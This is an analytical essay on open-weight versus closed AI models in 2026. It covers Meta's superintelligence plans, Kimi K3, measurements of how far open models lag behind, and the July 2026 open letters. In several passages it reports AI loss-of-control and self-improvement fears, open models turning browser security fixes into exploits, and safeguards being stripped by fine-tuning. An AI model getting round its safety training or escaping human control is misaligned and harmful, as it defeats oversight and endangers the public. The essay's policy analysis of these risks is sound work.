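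She keeps her comparative advantage in reports in every row, so there is always some wage at which an employer would rather hire her than use the machine. But she can't live on $1 an hour, and in most rich countries it would be illegal to pay her that little. If her desk and a manager's time cost more than she earns for the company, she won't have a job. So comparative advantage can keep people employed while their wages fall, but it may not keep them employed where wages can't fall far enough.

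Zuckerberg would answer that machine time will stay valuable because AI can invent an unlimited number of useful things. He may be right, but he also promises to build enough computing power for everyone and sell it at the lowest possible price, which would tend to lower its value. The more inventions those machines produce, the more likely the next one is to be worth less. Under his argument, wages are protected only if good uses for computing power multiply as fast as computing power itself. Pay has the same ceiling in Restrepo's model of an economy after AGI.

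None of this is a reason to prefer open or closed models, since both need the same machines. A cheaper open model might even bring more machines into competition with the person writing reports.

Zuckerberg also expects individuals' abilities to grow at least as fast as automation, citing "recent statistics" that he doesn't name. He predicts new jobs such as running a one-person toy studio or designing personal medical treatments, and expects companies to become smaller and more numerous. Meta is already cutting staff while it buys more machines. According to Observer, in May 2026 it told roughly 8,000 employees that they would lose their jobs and moved about 7,000 others into AI roles, while planning to invest $125 billion to $145 billion over the year, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. The layoffs don't show that AI had taken over those people's work, but the small companies Zuckerberg predicts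 would have to exist already to employ them.

### Access without control

Most people would use the superintelligence Zuckerberg envisions as a service from Meta. He promises a free version for billions of people and a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see a user's information. He also wants each agent to follow its user's goals, not the company's. If Meta delivers all this, users will have more say over their AI than they have over most online services today.

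Meta would still set the legal and safety limits, choose the model and decide what the free version can do. It would also have its own interests. PPC Land, a news site about the advertising business, points out that the essay never mentions advertising. In one of Zuckerberg's examples, his agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. A company funded by advertising could earn a lot by influencing which brand of flour the agent buys, and the family might never notice.

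Access would also be unequal. People who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction, which Zuckerberg says would direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But a bid depends on what someone can afford and on how much they value the computing. A student who needs an hour of it to prepare for an exam may lose to a hedge fund that values the hour only slightly. PPC Land notes that the essay doesn't explain how the auction would work. Meta's best models already go to paying customers first. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that, at launch, Muse Wonder was to power Meta's personal agent initially for subscribers, and Muse Wonder Full was for subscribers to Meta's coding tool.

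Zuckerberg says that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This makes a hurried launch harder. But Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, so he could remove directors who kept blocking him, and the public has no vote.

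Muse Spark Open gives its users much more control. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A law firm or a cooperative with that equipment could use the model for confidential work, and Meta couldn't read the files or withdraw the model. Most households won't buy two such machines and would depend on a hosting company. Meta keeps some power over those companies. Any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must get a separate licence from Meta before selling access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

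Meta's service therefore mainly gives more people access. Its open weights also give people control, but only people with the hardware to run the model, which is weaker than the one Meta sells.

### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was "arriving" and that what people did over the next year would shape the world they lived in. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that, with Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still examining the proof, but independent experts thought it almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

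Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI would probably automate it too. In a passage that Raj (2026) quotes in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang said AI still lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of that list, but they think such obstacles will take decades to overcome. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, while testing an idea by experiment can take months.

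He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are. He criticised colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his call for "meaningfully different actions" from the whole industry. His view is gloomier than that of Zuckerberg, who had written in August that an AI directing its own goals was "not inherently harmful" so long as people kept the balance of power.

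Critics complained that Wang proposed almost nothing. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with much of the warning but noted that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian wants developers to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate an international agreement that includes China, according to Common Dreams. By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had called catastrophe scenarios ridiculous a week before Wang's post, according to iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026).

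Wang answered on 23 November that Meta had delayed the launch of Muse for months and had joined other companies in a voluntary safety accord. He added that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving people rather than for self-improvement. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces this second post. Meta had told the British Parliament in October that it had criteria for stopping, slowing or withholding a model.

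Wang's warning has consequences for open release, though neither the published extracts nor his reply to critics mentions it. A promise to limit self-improvement binds only the companies that make it, and someone who downloads a model able to do AI research can use all their machines to improve that model. In October, Wang had said he expected open-source AI to dominate the industry, and he welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open. If he is right about how quickly AI will automate research, Meta will find it harder to justify publishing Muse Spark Open's successors.

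## Kimi K3: how far open models trail closed ones

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched its best model, Kimi K3, as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Meta, by contrast, sells its best model and publishes a weaker one. Open models can spread power only if they are good enough to compete with closed ones, but the closer they get in capability, the less time anyone has to prepare for their misuse.

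### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. It is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains 896 smaller networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them on each piece of text. As a result, about 104 billion parameters, less than 4 percent of the total, are active at any moment, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

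Moonshot released the weights under its own licence. The company says anyone can use K3 freely for internal research or in products, according to *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But the research firm RedMonk found the terms stricter than those of the earlier Kimi K2, as @IT reported in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

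Moonshot admitted that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and most independent tests showed the same. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 ranked fourth in the world on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Another tester, Vals AI, initially ranked it second, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. By September, K3 was tenth on a newer version of the Vals index.

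K3 did much worse at hacking. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together and found it significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test used 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measured how far a model got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged about 76 percent, while K3 couldn't complete the hardest stages, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 still beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open model. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

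### Why free weights are not free to use

Moonshot stores K3's weights in a compact format called MXFP4, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights fill

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The experts used for one piece of text take up only about 52 gigabytes of this, but the next piece may need different ones, so the computer has to keep them all ready. Muse Spark Open needs two Mac Studios, while K3's weights alone would nearly fill three.

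Running K3 is much cheaper when many people share a machine. Suppose renting a large enough computer costs $40 an hour. Someone who asks ten questions an hour pays $4 per question, but a hosting company that answers 10,000 an hour pays less than half a cent. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, and they can switch to another if the company raises its price or reads their files.

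RedMonk says K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* calls it only slightly cheaper than the leading Western models. Both could be right, because a model with a low price per token saves less if it needs more tokens to finish a task.

Other open models are far cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of long simulated cyberattacks. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also got less far in the attacks.

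People who want to run a model on their own computer have to use a smaller one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Home users therefore trail the frontier by longer than companies whose servers can run larger open models.

### How researchers measure the lag

The open-weight lag has no single value, because it depends on the test and on what counts as catching up. The most careful general estimate comes from Epoch AI, which used its Capabilities Index and worked as follows:

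1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the open-weight model with the highest score.
2. It then looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model.
3. It averaged the time between the two dates over the whole period.

The average lag was four months. To decide whether a closed model was "significantly better", Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This standard is generous because a model that is probably a little worse can still pass. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

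The size of the gap fits the stricter figure better. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so it takes (8 ÷ 15) × 12 = 6.4 months to rise 8 points.

Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the first figure covers nearly three years and the second only five months. Both figures also predate K3.

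*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures based on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. It counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's weights. K3 was 95 days behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

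Release-day figures understate how far open models trail, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch's daily average accounts for this. The same effect explains why Llama 3.1 can seem either early or late in catching up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Yet Raschka puts Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind at release, because he compares it with the newest closed model it had matched, rather than the oldest one that no open model had matched before.

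Lags in cybersecurity are longer. AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also put models in a simulated company network, where a full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks and because a model may stall from poor planning as well as poor hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for the later GLM-5.3, using an Epoch index limited to cybersecurity.

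| Measured by | Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | Capabilities Index | Best at each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | Best at each date | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
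| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

AISI put the gap in hacking at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it seems to have narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

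All the general estimates may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions secret, testers often send them to an outside hosting company instead of the Chinese developer, and some hosts may run the models badly.

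### Have open models fallen far behind?

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that open models would fall further behind, but that hasn't happened among models the public can use. Most estimates still put the lag between three and seven months, and even doubling Epoch's four-month estimate gives only eight.

He was counting on the leaders' secret algorithms. Moonshot says K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing power as K2's did. This is the company's own figure, but Moonshot has published the technical report and some of the software, so others can check and copy much of the work. Anthropic or OpenAI may have better methods that outsiders don't know about.

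The prediction could still prove right about unreleased models, such as the three that METR learned of at Anthropic. If a laboratory uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that matches it four months after it goes on sale is seven months behind.

For many buyers, the lag matters less than whether a model is good enough. RedMonk takes the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough standard for serious work, and thinks open models reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which is surely an exaggeration, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

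### The same lag when progress is faster

A four-month lag means more when AI improves quickly. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every *D* months, a model that is *L* months behind has

2^(−L/D)

of the leader's horizon. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months, the leader has doubled once since it was where the open model is now, so the open model can complete tasks half as long.

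| Doubling time | Open model's share, 4 months behind | Open model's share, 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 67% | 55% |
| 4 months | 50% | 35% |
| 2 months | 25% | 13% |
| 1 month | 6% | 2% |

The first two rows use METR's doubling times before and since 2024. A one-month doubling time is hypothetical, but an intelligence explosion would bring that kind of speed. At that rate, an open model that could handle a two-day task would be competing with a closed model that could handle a task of about a month.

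The calculation mixes two scales, because the lags come mostly from general indices and cyber tests, not from METR's time horizons. A model four months behind on Epoch's index might be two or eight months behind in the length of task it can complete. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures both the lag and the doubling time on one scale, though only for hacking. It puts GLM-5, an open model, 5.7 months behind the leaders. The doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months, so the formula gives GLM-5 half the leaders' horizon of just over three hours. But horizons also depend on how many tokens a model can use. When the testers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry its failed tasks with up to 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

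The table also assumes that the lag stays the same while progress speeds up. If AI made everyone's research four times as fast, the doubling time would fall from four months to one, but the lag might also fall from four months to one, in which case the open model would still have half the leader's horizon. The lower rows describe a future in which only the leaders speed up, for instance because they use their best AI for research and keep it from everyone else.

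Moonshot has at least begun to use its own AI this way. It says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the small programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. Kernel optimisation is a narrow part of AI research, and nobody outside the company has checked the claim.

Open models can still do harm even in the bottom row. Faster progress makes their horizon a smaller fraction of the leader's, but it doesn't give a hospital any more time to repair its software.

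In October 2026 Epoch showed how much damage a model can do even when it trails the best closed ones. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and its developers publish security fixes before all of those users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking, turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A better closed model might have found the flaws first, but it couldn't have protected people who hadn't yet received the update.

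### What could widen or close the gap

The closed American companies have an advantage in chips. About 72 percent of the computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 went to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. China's chip shortage affects customers as well as research. Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions after K3 drew more users than the company expected.

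Yet despite a sevenfold difference in chips, the lag has been only a few months. One reason may be that following is easier than leading, since the follower knows what is possible and can skip some dead ends. The difference in chips also can't explain why America's own open models are further behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 175 days behind at release, almost three times as far as K3.1 Pro. The American companies with the strongest models have mostly chosen not to publish them. Chips could matter more if AI took over research, because each additional AI researcher would need computing power to run.

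Distillation helps developers that are behind. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is much cheaper than finding good answers through trial and error. American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling models without permission. According to RedMonk, developers whose models are distilled usually object on the basis of their terms of service rather than copyright, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

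The Decoder suggests that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. This is plausible for hacking, because closed models refuse many such requests and so provide few answers to copy. It explains the mathematics results less well, because closed models don't refuse mathematics questions. Moonshot may just have put more effort into coding, which has more customers.

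Distillation also doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't use. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its best systems for its own research, followers could distill only the older ones it sold. This secrecy would slow followers down and hide how far behind they were. But the company would lose sales, and both OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue to pay for chips.

Published research helps open developers catch up, but closed developers benefit from it too. Anthropic can read Moonshot's technical report and use anything good in it without publishing its own methods. So open research narrows the gap most when it contains ideas the leaders already had.

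### Why Chinese developers publish, and for how long

Moonshot presents openness as a way to reach AGI. When it released the weights, it said that "a broad and open ecosystem is the best soil to nurture it", according to Global Times. It also mentioned cheaper access, privacy and users' control over their data, reasons that would apply to any useful AI, however soon AGI arrives.

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and would not become closed. He thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage when technology was changing so fast, and that openness helped attract talented people. Sutskever had made the same argument about recruitment at OpenAI in 2016, but OpenAI did not stay open.

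Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, is more pessimistic about jobs than most people who sell AI. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he said AI might start to replace workers within five to ten years and could take over the rest of their work in 10 to 20. He wanted technology companies to act as defenders of society when that happened. DeepSeek would struggle to do this through its models, because anyone can download the weights and it can't control how employers use them.

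Some Chinese developers have already held back strong models. Epoch's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through the company's service. Alibaba has since published the weights of the much larger 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max, but under a licence that restricts commercial use. The company still releases some strong models, but less freely than when it put few conditions on them.

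Z.AI said it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI called this the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay that way, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia has worked with Z.AI on managing such risks, so it isn't neutral. RedMonk finds that delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights are growing across the industry and becoming more commercially motivated. Even Moonshot kept K3's weights private for 11 days after announcing the model.

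Publishing is also an expensive way to compete. By midday on the day Moonshot announced K3, shares in Z.AI's parent company, Zhipu, had fallen by about 22 percent, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, by about 14 percent. Customers can easily leave one open model for a better one. Chinese government support, including a fund of about $8 billion, makes it easier for several of these companies to keep publishing. But Moonshot was reportedly seeking $2 billion from investors before a possible stock market listing, and those investors will want a return.

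A company three months behind gives up little by publishing its weights, because customers who want the best model will buy it elsewhere anyway. If Moonshot took the lead, keeping its weights secret would be worth far more, and it would have to decide whether to withhold them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

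## The two open letters of July 2026

By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models were good enough to worry the American government. That month, some officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using them. Within days, two groups published open letters to Washington, and OpenAI backed both. In the first letter, technology companies defended open weights, and in the second, employees of the leading AI developers asked for a way to slow the most advanced AI research.

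### Who signed what

The first letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on Friday 24 July with 25 signatories. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

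Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's position in a statement on Monday 27 July. The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on Tuesday. Its signatories are individuals. A copy of Tuesday's list has 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

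A small minority of each company's staff signed. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, of about 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign.

OpenAI is the company that most clearly supported both letters. It signed the first and endorsed the second, and Altman said it had helped with the second letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google and Meta signed the first letter, and some of their senior staff signed the second. The second letter's signatories also include a Luke Drago and a Rudolf Laine, both at the AI company Thinking Machines. They are presumably the Drago and Laine who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* and want open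 models to be widely available.

### What they asked for

The companies behind the first letter want the US government to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of testing models;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower legal and commercial rules.

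They argue that open weights let a business choose a cheap model for easy work, keep its own data and leave a supplier it dislikes. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The letter doesn't mention AGI or workers whom AI might replace. The word "job" appears only where the companies recommend matching "the right model to the right job". They write that competition, by which they mean competition between companies, stops the gains from AI from ending up in a few hands. That is separate from the worry about income passing from workers to whoever controls the AI. In the earlier worked example, an open model saved the buyer another $7 a task, but the worker lost her $40 whether or not the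 model was open.

*Pacing the Frontier* is much shorter, and its argument depends entirely on automated AI research. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating such research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories want the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research.

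They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagree about whether a slowdown will be necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

The signatories don't specify the tools either. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, would begin by making American developers disclose more about their training, their internal use of models and the pace of progress. Countries would then need a way to verify one another's promises. Another colleague, Geoff Penington, warned of antitrust problems, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

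Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter far too mild. The signatories want time to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight", and he doubts that either would contain a system that keeps improving itself. TheZvi agrees that the letter understates the danger but defends its vagueness, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. The vagueness also makes it hard to tell what each signatory would support once the tools existed.

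### When the two letters conflict

OpenAI backed both letters, which is consistent because the first is about who can use models and the second is about how fast the strongest ones improve. A government could limit automated research at the largest laboratories and still let anyone publish a model too weak to do such research.

The two aims conflict once an open-weight model can do AI research well. Suppose five laboratories have a million chips each and agree to use no more than a tenth of them for automated research, or 500,000 chips in total. One of the five publishes a model that can do the research. If 50 other companies with 20,000 chips each start using it, they have a million chips at work, twice as many as the five laboratories. The 50 companies would probably use their chips less efficiently, because each would repeat some of the others' work. But inspectors would have to watch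 55 companies instead of five.

The letters also imply different standards of evidence. The companies want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". For open weights, this standard has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's plan to wait for harmful examples, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are released. The researchers want to be able to act before harm occurs. Neither group explains what finding would show that it is time to restrict open models.

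The companies' comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers fix it and users install the fix because it protects them. That would also work for a hidden fault in an open model if the fault harmed the person running it. But a criminal who has removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install a safer version.

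### Amodei's position

Amodei has written more than most AI executives about both fast progress and its economic effects. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that such a system could be only one or two years away, though possibly much further. He wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger.

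By June Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposed regulating the strongest models much as the United States regulates aircraft. Developers whose models exceeded a set amount of computing power would have to let qualified outsiders test them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release or reverse it.

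The essay doesn't mention open-weight models, and the proposal fits them badly. Nobody can reverse the release of weights, so a regulator would have to stop a dangerous model before its release. Amodei also wants developers to protect their weights from theft, but doesn't explain how this would apply to a company that intends to publish them.

Anthropic's 27 July statement fills some of these gaps. Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He described two fears.

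The first risk is that an authoritarian government could build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks it makes no difference whether such a model has open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. The second risk is that people could use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the model itself might not do what people want. Open weights increase this risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't help much, because terrorists and criminals rarely operate as legitimate American businesses.

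He proposed three measures instead:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.
3. Require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to some because biological weapons threaten it too.

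Amodei agreed with the first letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus from easily available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

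Tests can settle only part of this question. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps someone design a virus, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on vaccine factories, hospitals and how quickly officials react. Two countries with the same test result could therefore face very different risks.

#### His worry about concentrated power

Amodei shares some of the fears that lead others to favour open models. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports Amodei's unease at how suddenly, and almost by accident, power has become concentrated in the AI industry. The June essay warns of an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and compares today's AI companies with the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state. Amodei concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

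His remedies are regulation and stronger internal checks on AI companies, such as the independent trust that helps to govern Anthropic. He doesn't suggest publishing the weights, but another of his proposals gives a good reason to do so. He thinks anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them. If the model were closed, the government could end that access by ordering the company to stop providing it. The June order cut off everyone who used Fable 5, whereas a law firm with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. However, publishing the weights wouldn't be a safe way to secure this right if the government used a model too dangerous to publish.

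### Can a developer's off switch protect anyone?

Mozilla signed the first letter, and its chief technology officer, Krikorian, disputed that developers of closed models have a useful off switch. A developer can cut off its own customers under their contract, but it can't cut off someone who runs another company's open model. Krikorian thinks the attackers Amodei worries about were never customers. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, and many publishers of the strongest ones are outside the US government's reach.

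He is right that an American developer can't switch off a Chinese model, and Amodei makes a similar point against banning Chinese models. But this is a weaker argument for publishing the best American model. Attackers may avoid closed services because the provider can refuse their requests and close their accounts. If so, keeping the best model closed denies them its abilities until an open model catches up. That delay was four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests.

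Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes TheZvi, takes the opposite view. One heading in TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Tse and colleagues, who include staff of a company that publishes open models, confirm much of the technical problem:

- An attacker can get the model itself to write the few harmful examples needed to undo its safety training.
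- Researchers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.
- The gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them grows as models get larger.

Filtering the training data still offers some protection, so "nothing" is too strong. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which he thinks might make open weights safer. Neither method has solved the problem yet.

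### Commercial motives on both sides

Krikorian also points out that the loudest warnings about open models came when models had become cheap and companies were starting to compete over the software around them. He adds that this isn't evidence of a conspiracy. The timing doesn't fit Amodei, who by Krikorian's own account told Congress in 2023, three years before Kimi K3, that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path".

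Anthropic would still gain from what Amodei proposes, though he writes that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. Denying Chinese developers chips and stopping them from distilling American models would hold back Anthropic's rivals in every market, while a ban on using Chinese models would protect Anthropic only in the United States.

The signatories of the first letter have at least as much at stake. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* notes that they include Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, and the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anyone who downloads a large open model needs chips or a cloud service to run it. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model. Axios points out that both, like Anthropic, depend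 on selling closed models.

Truthout thinks both letters lead to the same future, in which everyone uses open models while a few companies own the strongest models and help write the rules for them. Meta's current practice of selling its best model and publishing a weaker one already looks a little like this. Truthout also criticises both groups for leaving out how AI will change work and increase inequality.

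On 2 July, before either letter appeared, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski proposed another way to spread power. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* rejects openness "at all costs" and calls for a research commons. Public money and donations would pay for computing on a scale close to that of the leading laboratories, so that scientists could study the most advanced AI without working for those laboratories.

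Konwinski's example of the problem is an Anthropic policy that could have quietly made a product's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski's criticism is more about the company's belief that the choice was its own than about the choice itself.

Members of a commons could check claims that outsiders can't currently verify, such as Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research. They could also study a dangerous model without publishing it. But training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski accepts that the commons couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets. A commons would give more researchers a say in how AI develops, but it wouldn't replace the income of office workers who lose their jobs to AI.

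### Release by tested capability

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, a developer can decide model by model, according to what tests show. Özcan and colleagues proposed such a system in 2025, and Tse and colleagues set out a more detailed one in November 2026 with three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights |
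| Yellow | Tolerable with further protection | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

For models in the middle, Özcan and colleagues suggest copying UK Biobank, which gives medical data only to approved researchers. A developer could also let scientists experiment with a model on the developer's computers without handing over the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

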